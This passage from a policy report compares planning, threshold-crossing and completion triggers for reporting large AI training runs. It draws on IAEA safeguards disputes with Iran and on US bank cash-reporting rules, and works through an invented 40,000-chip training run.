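The dispute soon affected inspections as well. Iran had already sent design information for a reactor under construction at Arak, but it now refused to let inspectors check that information, arguing that the reactor was far from receiving nuclear material. The IAEA answered that Code 3.1 only governed when Iran had to send the design, and that the right to verify the design applied at every stage of construction.

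The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) describes Iran's late notices as inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, but says it is difficult to call them a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the agreement's wording was broad and the IAEA had long accepted the older deadline as satisfying it. By contrast, it says without reservation that refusing access to Arak was inconsistent with the agreement.

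The EU's rules for AI have a similar weakness, because the request for an estimate before pre-training appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. A developer that waited longer could argue that it had followed the AI Act. This argument would be stronger than Iran's in one respect, because the developer never agreed to the guidelines.

### The dispute over Fordow

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later, the United States, Britain and France publicly revealed the site, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*. The plant was at Fordow, near Qom. Inspectors who visited in October found space for about 3,000 uranium enrichment centrifuges, but none in place. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) says that Iran planned to begin operations in 2011.

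The notice would have been early under the 1976 version, which would have set the deadline around mid-2010 at the earliest, but it was about two years late under the version Iran had accepted in 2003. Iran told the agency that it had allocated the site to the project and started building the plant in the second half of 2007.

It also mattered whether Iran had decided to build the plant before it withdrew from the new version in March 2007. If so, it had broken a rule that it still accepted at the time. Western intelligence agencies claimed that construction had begun before the withdrawal, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Waiting for Answers on Fordo*. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) presented the opposing case. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, had said that construction began in 2008.

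Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, but the Institute for Science and International Security (2009) pointed out that the plant may have used existing tunnels. The images could not establish when the government decided to put centrifuges there, so the IAEA asked to see the original drawings and speak to the project manager and designers.

An authority enforcing a planning trigger for AI would need similar evidence, which is another reason to base the trigger on a dated document, such as a budget approval, and to require the company to keep that document.

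According to the IAEA, the missing notice gave inspectors less time to prepare and made them less confident that Iran had no other undeclared plants under construction. Confidence also depends on timely notices in AI reporting. An authority that has received no notice has some reason to believe that no large training run is planned if developers agree on when a notice is due, but very little if they interpret the deadline differently.

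Iran later applied the new version again, but stopped on 23 February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by the Director General, calls Iran the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not follow the new version. The IAEA has received no early designs for the new reactors Iran has announced. In June 2026, the IAEA's Board passed a resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that again stressed Iran's legal obligation. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions.

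A notice may be of little use if inspectors cannot get access to the site. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but that day Israel began a bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

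Notices under BIS's proposed rule would have had a similar limit, because the rule gave officials no right to test the model.

### Why a training run is harder to watch than a reactor

A nuclear plant takes years to build. By Iran's account, Fordow's planned opening was about four years after construction began, so a notice two years late still reached inspectors before the centrifuges were in place. Most large training runs last two to six months, so a notice two years late would arrive long after the developer had finished the model and probably after it had released a successor.

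AI rules can use the same stages as Code 3.1, but the intervals need to be much shorter. A notice 180 days before training would often come too early, because the developer would still be planning its infrastructure.

A reactor is also easier to recognise than a training run because it contains specialised equipment and stays in one place. Fordow shows, however, that a country can hide a plant's purpose. A data centre can train models, run experiments and serve customers on the same chips, and its exterior doesn't change when a training run begins. In this respect, a nuclear plant is more like the data centre than the run. An authority could learn about a new data centre months or years ahead, but it would still need a separate notice when a developer committed the chips to a particular model.

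The benefit of influencing a design early does carry over to AI. Before a run starts, an authority could ask the developer to save copies of the model at set intervals for testing and to keep records of chip use. These measures are easy to plan in advance, but nobody can recover an intermediate copy that the developer never saved.

Enforcement is also different. The IAEA's Board can report a country to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot force the country to comply. An AI developer cannot suspend a law that applies to it, and a court can decide what the reporting trigger means. An AI dispute is therefore unlikely to last nearly two decades, but even an ordinary court case could easily outlast a training run.

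### How American banks add up cash

The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks, casinos and some other businesses to send the Treasury Department a currency transaction report when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in one business day. They have 15 days to file the report, which identifies the person and the transactions.

The Treasury set the threshold in 1972. In 1987, it added an aggregation rule to stop customers from avoiding reports by making several smaller payments, as the GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) explains. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the federal government for Congress.) A bank must treat separate transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person, and it counts cash paid in and cash taken out separately. A few examples show how the rule works:

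- A customer deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 at another branch in the afternoon. If the bank knows about both deposits, it must report the total of $11,000.
- A customer deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 on the same day. The bank files no report, because neither total exceeds $10,000.
- A customer deposits $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday. Neither day's total requires a report.
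- A customer deposits $6,000 at each of two unrelated banks on the same day. Neither bank has to file a report.

The customer in the last two examples may still be committing a crime. Federal law prohibits splitting transactions to avoid a report, which is called structuring, and the penalty can be up to five years in prison even if the money is legal. The offence depends on the customer's purpose, so a shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 every evening because that is what the shop earned has done nothing wrong.

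Banks also have to file suspicious activity reports on transactions, generally of $5,000 or more, that may involve money laundering or other crimes, including apparent structuring. A series of deposits just below $10,000 can therefore lead to a report even though none passes the threshold for cash reports.

### Millions of reports that few investigators open

Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports from fiscal year 2014 to 2023, according to GAO. The American Bankers Association, an industry group, says banks now file 20 million a year. GAO found that law enforcement agencies used the Treasury's search portal to open about 5.4% of the reports filed over the decade. In 2023, they opened less than 3% of the reports through the portal and their own systems combined.

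These figures are consistent with a useful system. The 5.4% amounts to about nine million reports, and many agencies told GAO in an earlier study that cash reports were an important source of information. Investigators can search the archived reports when they have a suspect, so nobody has to read most of them.

The cost is harder to isolate because banks use the same staff and software for several duties. In its 2020 review of 11 banks, GAO estimated that complying with all the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements, including customer checks and suspicious activity reports, cost each bank between about $14,000 and $21 million in 2018.

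GAO also found that filers considered parts of the aggregation rule unclear and that some agencies had no use for large reports combining the transactions of unrelated people. It recommended clearer rules and fewer unused reports, and the Treasury bureau in charge agreed.

Inflation has made the problem worse. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 by 2023. GAO says that this adjustment would have reduced the number of reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014. The American Bankers Association wants a threshold of at least $30,000. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

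### What AI rules can borrow from banking

The one-day window would not work for AI. A run that uses 10^26 FLOP over 90 days uses about 1.1 × 10^24 a day, so its daily total would never come near a 10^26 threshold. The EU avoids this problem by counting compute over a model's whole life.

A developer could still hide a run by dividing the work among several cloud providers or related companies. A ban on splitting would let an authority punish this even if each part stayed below the threshold. But the authority would have to prove that the developer split the run to avoid reporting it, which is difficult because developers also have ordinary business reasons to use several providers.

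The ban should not cover a developer that trains a smaller model to stay below the threshold. Someone who deposits $9,900 of a $15,000 payment to avoid a report still has the other $5,100, but a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP has used less compute and has no hidden compute to report.

A duty to report suspicious activity would be most useful if it applied to cloud providers. They could report several linked accounts that each stay just below the threshold, or a customer whose usage does not match its declared plans. Heim and colleagues propose something similar. But cloud providers have very few known cases of hidden training runs from which to learn the warning signs, whereas banks have seen many cases of money laundering. A broad duty could therefore produce many reports about innocent customers.

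Banks also know the exact amount of cash, whereas a developer has to estimate its compute. A bank reports on its customers' money, so its report is more independent than a developer's report on its own training run. A cloud provider would be reporting on a customer too, but it has much less information than a bank and may not know whether the customer is training a model.

The low share of cash reports that investigators open is weak evidence of how useful AI notices would be. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds, so officials could read every notice. Even the 165 models forecast to exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028 would produce few notices by banking standards. Reading them would take little time, and most of the work would be testing the models.

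As computing becomes cheaper, more training runs pass a fixed compute threshold, just as inflation pushes more cash payments past $10,000. Raising the AI threshold would reduce the number of reports, but it would also leave more of the dangerous models unreported, because better training methods produce capable models with less compute.

AI regulators should be more careful about copying the 15-day filing period than any other part of the banking system. A two-week delay rarely matters for cash reports, because investigators often search them months or years later. But if a training run crosses the threshold ten days before it ends, a report filed 15 days after the crossing arrives five days after the run ends.

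## One training run reported under each of the three triggers

An invented training run with fixed numbers makes it easier to compare the triggers. Suppose a developer rents 40,000 chips from one cloud provider. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an Nvidia H100, and the run achieves a utilisation of 40%. The cluster then performs

40,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

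or about 1.38 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The developer plans to use 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 109 days. It does no further training afterwards.

| Date | Days of training | Compute used | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | 0 | 0 | Training starts |
| 27 April | 7 | 10^25 FLOP | Run passes the EU's threshold |
| 1 July | 72 | 10^26 FLOP | Run passes the threshold in the American rules |
| 6 August | 109 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Training ends |
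| 15 September | – | – | Developer releases the model |

The hardware costs about $105 million, or just under $1 million a day, at Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP. The reporting rules below are simplified versions of the laws and proposals already described, and they use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP unless stated otherwise.

### Reporting before training

Under the abandoned US proposal's quarterly calendar, a developer that has decided on the run by 15 April must give notice that day, five days before training starts. If the developer had already planned the run by mid-January, it would have included it in the January notice, giving the authority 95 days' warning.

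If the developer decides one day later, on 16 April, the deadline for its notice is delayed by three months, to 15 July. By then, training has been under way for 86 days and has used 79% of the planned compute. The developer has 30 days to answer the authority's questions. If the authority sends them immediately, the answers are due on 15 May in the first case and on 14 August in the second, eight days after training ends.

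A deadline counted from the decision avoids this jump. With two weeks to file, as in the EU, a developer that decides on 16 April must give notice by 30 April, ten days into training. A law could instead require notice at least two weeks before training starts. The same developer would then have to postpone its run until 30 April, which would cost about $10 million if the chips sat idle for those ten days.

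*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced models, would require authorisation for any training above a compute threshold. The agency would decide based solely on a document the developer submits. If the developer applied on 15 April and the agency took four weeks, training could not start before 13 May. Idle chips would cost about $22 million, giving the developer a strong reason to apply earlier. An approval rule therefore encourages early notice without defining when an idea becomes a plan, but it needs an agency that can decide quickly and has the power to refuse.

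### Reporting when the run passes the threshold

The run passes 10^26 FLOP on 1 July. If the developer has 15 days to report, the authority hears of it by 16 July, with 21 days of training left.

How much of a run remains at the crossing depends on its planned size. Let T be the threshold, P the planned total and R the compute used per day. At a steady pace, the run crosses the threshold after T/R days and ends after P/R days. The share left at the crossing is therefore

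(P/R − T/R) ÷ (P/R) = 1 − T/P.

The daily rate cancels out. In the example, the share is 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. The table gives the result for other planned totals on the same cluster.

| Planned total (FLOP) | Share left at the crossing | Days left at the crossing | When a 15-day report is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 × 10^26 | 1% | Less than 1 | 14 days after training ends |
| 1.05 × 10^26 | 5% | 4 | 11 days after training ends |
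| 1.2 × 10^26 | 17% | 14 | Within a day after training ends |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 33% | 36 | 21 days before training ends |
| 2 × 10^26 | 50% | 72 | 57 days before training ends |

This cluster performs about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 15 days. A developer that uses all the time allowed will therefore report any run planned below about 1.21 × 10^26 FLOP after it ends.

Using more chips leaves the authority less time. With 100,000 chips at the same utilisation, the run would take 43 days instead of 109. One third of the training would still remain when the run crossed the threshold, but it would take only 14 and a half days, so the 15-day report would arrive after training had ended. A three-day deadline would leave 33 days of training in the original example and 11 on the larger cluster. That deadline would be reasonable, because a developer that keeps a running total of compute already has the main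 figure.

A lower threshold also brings the report forward. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the run crosses it on 27 April with 93% of training left, and even a report made 15 days later arrives with almost four fifths left. For very large runs, this works almost like a notice at the start of training. As with any threshold, a run that ends just above it crosses only near the end of training. The lower threshold also covers many more models.

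The crossing date is also only as accurate as the running total. Chip failures would move the date in the example by less than a day, based on an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues that failures every three hours reduced utilisation by only about 1% in the training of Llama 3. A wrong figure for utilisation matters more. If the true compute is 30% higher than the developer's total, an error the European Commission would tolerate, the developer's total doesn't reach 10^26 until 23 July. The report is then due on 7 August, a day after training ends.

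### A run that grows past the threshold

Now suppose the developer plans to use only 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, so training would take 65 days and end on 24 June. It has nothing to report in April. On 17 June, it decides to extend training by ten days because the model is still improving. The total rises to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, the run crosses the threshold on 1 July, and training ends on 4 July.

If the developer must report a change of plan within a week, as MIRI proposed, the authority hears of the run by 24 June, ten days before it ends. If the developer has two weeks, the deadline is 1 July, three days before the end. The quarterly notice is due on 15 July and the 15-day crossing report on 16 July, both after training has finished.

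The quarterly notice might not have included this run at all. The proposed rule in the Federal Register applied to a company that "engages in, or plans" a large run, and by 15 July the developer is doing neither. BIS said in its introduction that the reports would also cover activities that had occurred during the quarter, but did not repeat this in the rule itself. This cluster could perform about 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP in the 91 days between the April and July filing dates. On a literal reading of the rule, a developer could decide on a run above the threshold and finish it between two filing dates without ever having to report it.

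The total can also grow without a new decision. If the developer fixed the run's length at 65 days and utilisation turns out to be 45% instead of 40%, the total is 1.01 × 10^26. If it fixed the amount of training data instead, higher utilisation only makes the run finish sooner. A first notice should therefore state which of the two the developer fixed.

Warnings below the threshold would help with runs that grow beyond their planned size. For their proposed identity checks, Egan and Heim suggest that cloud providers set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The same warnings could prompt a report to the authority. In this case, the 80% warning would come on 16 June, the day before the developer decides to continue, with about 17 days left in the extended run. It would also be a false alarm for every developer that stops at 0.9 × 10^26 as planned.

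Egan and Heim expect few such cases, because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. This was a plausible guess in 2023, when no law had yet tied a duty to the threshold. Developers now have a reason to plan runs just below it, so there may be more false alarms than Egan and Heim expected.

### Reporting after the run

With a 15-day deadline from the end of training, the report on the original run is due on 21 August. It contains the final total and the measured utilisation, and the developer can attach any test results it has. An authority that needs four weeks to prepare is ready on 18 September, three days after the release. With a three-day deadline, the report is due on 9 August and the authority is ready on 6 September, which leaves nine days for testing before the release.

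If the report is due only at release, as in California, it can arrive on 15 September, after 40 days of possible internal use.

### What an authority could still do

Suppose the authority can ask questions, require security measures, stop training and delay a release, and that it needs four weeks to prepare tests.

After a planning notice on 15 April, the testers are ready on 13 May, when 85 days of training remain. They can test intermediate copies of the model several times and compare the results with the developer's forecasts. After a crossing report on 16 July, they are ready on 13 August, a week after training ends and 33 days before release. They can no longer test the model during training, but they have more time with the finished model than they would after a prompt completion report.

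Security measures depend more on early notice. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer that estimates its compute in advance can have strong cybersecurity in place during training. In five days, an authority can ask for evidence of existing measures and object if they are missing, but a developer cannot rebuild a data centre. By 16 July, copies of a largely trained model have existed for weeks under whatever protection the developer chose.

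An order to stop the run costs the developer least before training starts, but the authority then has the least evidence to justify it. By 16 July, the developer has spent about $84 million on hardware and has a model trained with 80% of the planned compute. It could use or release that model even if it obeyed the order. An authority that intervenes after the run crosses the threshold would therefore also need power over saved copies of the model.

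A cloud provider could carry out the order. Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for providers to cut off a customer's account, and suggest that providers could also limit a customer's computing during an investigation. But providers currently can't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If the developer serves its existing products from the same account, cutting off the account would also interrupt them. An authority should normally send the order to the developer first and turn to the cloud provider if the developer refuses.

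The authority can delay the release after any of the three reports, as long as it receives the report beforehand. Early notice still helps, because testers who have been preparing since April need a shorter delay in September.

### Following the plan

Under a planning trigger, somebody should be able to check that the developer has reported important changes to its plan. The declared total can be used to set a limit. If the developer announced 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the law allowed it to exceed that by 10%, the same cluster would reach the limit on 17 August. A cloud provider that knew the declared dates could ask for an explanation if the training job was still running after that. Heim and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which a run could be paused if it used more compute than its current approval allowed. That would suit a system of approvals, but under a simple duty to report,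 the developer should only have to send a new notice.

### Keeping a running total

For a crossing trigger, the developer needs a total for each model, which it can update daily with the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues recommend letting developers report averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip. They note that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour, which would make individual logs unwieldy.

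A cloud provider can calculate its own total, but the result depends heavily on the utilisation it assumes. If it assumes that the chips always run at full speed, its total for the example reaches 10^26 on 18 May, six weeks too early. If it assumes 60% utilisation, the total reaches the threshold on 7 June. At 20%, the total doesn't reach the threshold before training ends.

The interval between checks matters too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's compute from billing records and usage logs and report it twice a year. These audits are designed to check compliance with possible future limits on how much computing foreign cloud providers may sell.

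Half-yearly audits would be too slow for a crossing trigger. If the periods ended on 30 June and 31 December, the example run would use 9.95 × 10^25 FLOP in the first period and about 5.05 × 10^25 in the second. Neither figure exceeds the threshold, so auditors would miss the run unless they carried its total over between periods. Even then, the authority would learn of the crossing only after 31 December. Such an audit could still expose a developer that had failed to report.

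### Recording the end of a run

A completion trigger requires less monitoring during training, but somebody has to establish when the run ended. The developer's logs contain the date, and power consumption can help confirm it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that large training runs draw a distinctive, sustained amount of power, so a drop in early August would fit the reported end date. Continued high consumption would not disprove that date, since the developer may have started another job on the same chips.

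The records must also be kept until someone needs them. If the authority first hears of the model at its release on 15 September, the records of the first days of training will be almost five months old. Heim and colleagues argue that records kept by cloud providers can help investigators establish who was responsible for an incident and what went wrong. For that purpose, keeping the records for several years would be more sensible than keeping them only until the release.

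*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that reporting rules cannot be verified or enforced without insight into how computing resources are used. That goes too far for models that reach the public. Erben and colleagues describe how an authority could estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores and investigate if the estimate is well above what the developer reported. Electricity use offers another check. But estimates from benchmark scores are rough and require access to the model, so the argument is much stronger for models that a company keeps to itself.

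### Which customers a cloud provider needs to meter

Metering every cloud customer would be wasteful, because most of them could not reach 10^26 FLOP in any realistic time. The hardware formula gives the smallest number of chips that could:

N = T ÷ (H × U × L)

T is the threshold, H the peak speed of a chip, U the utilisation and L the longest duration considered, in seconds. For 10^26 FLOP in 180 days, with the chips and utilisation of the example, N, the number of chips needed, is about 16,000. A provider could exempt customers with fewer chips and keep a running total of compute only for the rest. The customer in the example has 40,000 chips, so the provider would start counting on the first day.

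*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* supports this approach in a different setting. It says one can rule out a large training run by showing that the hardware can't perform one. It also suggests dividing chips into small groups, with connections between them too slow for ordinary large-scale training across several groups. A cloud provider could exempt a customer whose chips were arranged this way, even if their total exceeded the cut-off.

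The cut-off of 16,000 chips is a little too high. At 60% utilisation, about 10,700 chips would be enough, and a developer training for 300 days at that rate would need only about 6,400. Few developers would accept that delay, but one that wanted to avoid reporting might. A careful authority would therefore set the cut-off below 10,000 chips and express it in peak operations per second, so that it stayed valid for faster chips.

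BIS's threshold for reporting computing clusters was much higher, at 10^20 operations per second, or 100,000 of these chips. The cluster in the example has a peak speed of 4 × 10^19, less than half the threshold, yet it reaches 10^26 FLOP in 72 days. Heim and colleagues had already pointed out that the threshold would not capture every cluster able to train an advanced model.

Looking at capacity also helps when a developer moves from one cloud to another. Suppose it trains for about 36 days with each of three providers in turn. Each provider supplies only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of the threshold, but can see that the customer is using 40,000 chips. For this reason, Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total. The method fails if the developer rents 10,000 chips from each of four providers at the same time, because each provider's share is then below 16,000.

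Some customers above the cut-off will be running finished models for their users, not training any. The provider would meter them too, but would not have to report anything to the authority unless the total passed the threshold. Avellar and Grunewald would similarly limit the audits they propose to customers above a set level of use in places with a high risk of prohibited uses, because they consider the audits "relatively invasive".

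### The burden on developers and cloud providers

The quarterly calendar requires the most paperwork. For this one run, the developer would file notices in April and July, answer two rounds of questions and send the seven quarterly affirmations if it then did no more reportable work. A single notice tied to the decision to train would involve much less.

Under a crossing trigger, the developer sends one figure and a short description of the run. It has to keep a running total of compute, but a company spending almost $1 million a day on hardware will want to know how well it uses that hardware anyway. A completion report takes more effort if it includes test results, although the developer would run many of those tests for its own purposes.

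The cloud provider's burden depends on whether the law requires information from it. If only developers report, the provider just has to keep its billing records. If it must confirm planned runs, it can check the reservation when it signs the contract. If it must report threshold crossings, it has more work, because it has to monitor its large customers continuously and decide which of their jobs count toward the threshold.

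### False reports and missed runs

A planning trigger produces a false report when the developer cancels the run or stops at 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP because the results are poor. It misses runs that a developer conceals or enlarges late. If reports are due quarterly, it can also miss runs that begin and end between two filing dates.

When developers report crossings themselves, false reports should be rare, because by then the compute has been used. Cloud providers will make more mistakes. Egan and Heim estimate that a customer's total compute use can be two to four times that of the final training run, because developers repeatedly refine their models. A customer whose final run uses only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore reach a total of 10^26 FLOP.

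The same problem can also make a provider report too early on a run that does later cross the threshold. If the developer in the example had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments before 20 April, the provider's total would have passed the threshold on 9 June, about three weeks before the run itself did. Heim and colleagues suggest letting customers show that they used their computing to train several smaller models instead of one large one. That would prevent some false reports, but the provider would need time to ask its customer before contacting the authority.

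A completion report has the most reliable figures. But a run goes unreported if the developer never declares that training has ended or, where release is the trigger, never releases the model. Unreported runs are harder to count than unnecessary reports, so an authority that judges its rule only by the number of unnecessary reports will tend to favour reporting too late.

### Combining reports

Planning and completion reports work well together. In the example, the authority could prepare from 15 April, learn in early August that the model was finished, and begin its final tests at once. The completion report could be short, giving the final compute, the end date and any differences from the plan.

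Another report when the run crosses the threshold would add little here, because the authority would already expect the run to pass 10^26 around 1 July. It would be more useful for the run that grew from 0.9 × 10^26 to 1.04 × 10^26. A law could therefore require a crossing report only from developers that had not given notice of a planned run above the threshold. With a three-day deadline, the report on the enlarged run would be due on 4 July, the day training ended, which is too late to influence training but leaves time to test the model before release.

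Crossing and completion reports without an earlier notice are a weaker combination. If both had a 15-day deadline, the reports for the original run would be due on 16 July and 21 August. For a run that ended at 1.05 × 10^26, they would be due less than four days apart, both after training, so two reports would give hardly more warning than one.

The table compares single reports on the original run. It assumes that the developer decided on the run by 15 April and that both later reports have a 15-day deadline.

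| | Planning trigger | Crossing trigger | Completion trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report due | 15 April | 16 July | 21 August |
| Training left | All 109 days | 21 days | None |
| Possible action, given the legal power | Question the plan, check security, prepare tests, stop the run before it starts | Ask for early results, improve security, stop the last fifth of training, prepare to test the finished model | Examine final results, protect the finished weights, delay release |
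| What somebody must watch | Changes to the plan | Compute used so far | End of training and retained records |
| Burden on the developer | Forecast, updates and disclosure of plans | Running total and a short report | Final report and record-keeping |
| Burden on the cloud provider | Little, unless it must confirm the reservation | Metering of large customers if it must report or check totals | Keeping billing and usage records |
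| Main cause of false reports | Cancelled or reduced runs | Experiments and other work included in a provider's total | Errors in the final estimate near the threshold |
| Main cause of missed or late reports | Late decisions and undeclared growth | Runs that end soon after crossing; totals that are too low | Runs kept open; models never released, if release is the trigger |
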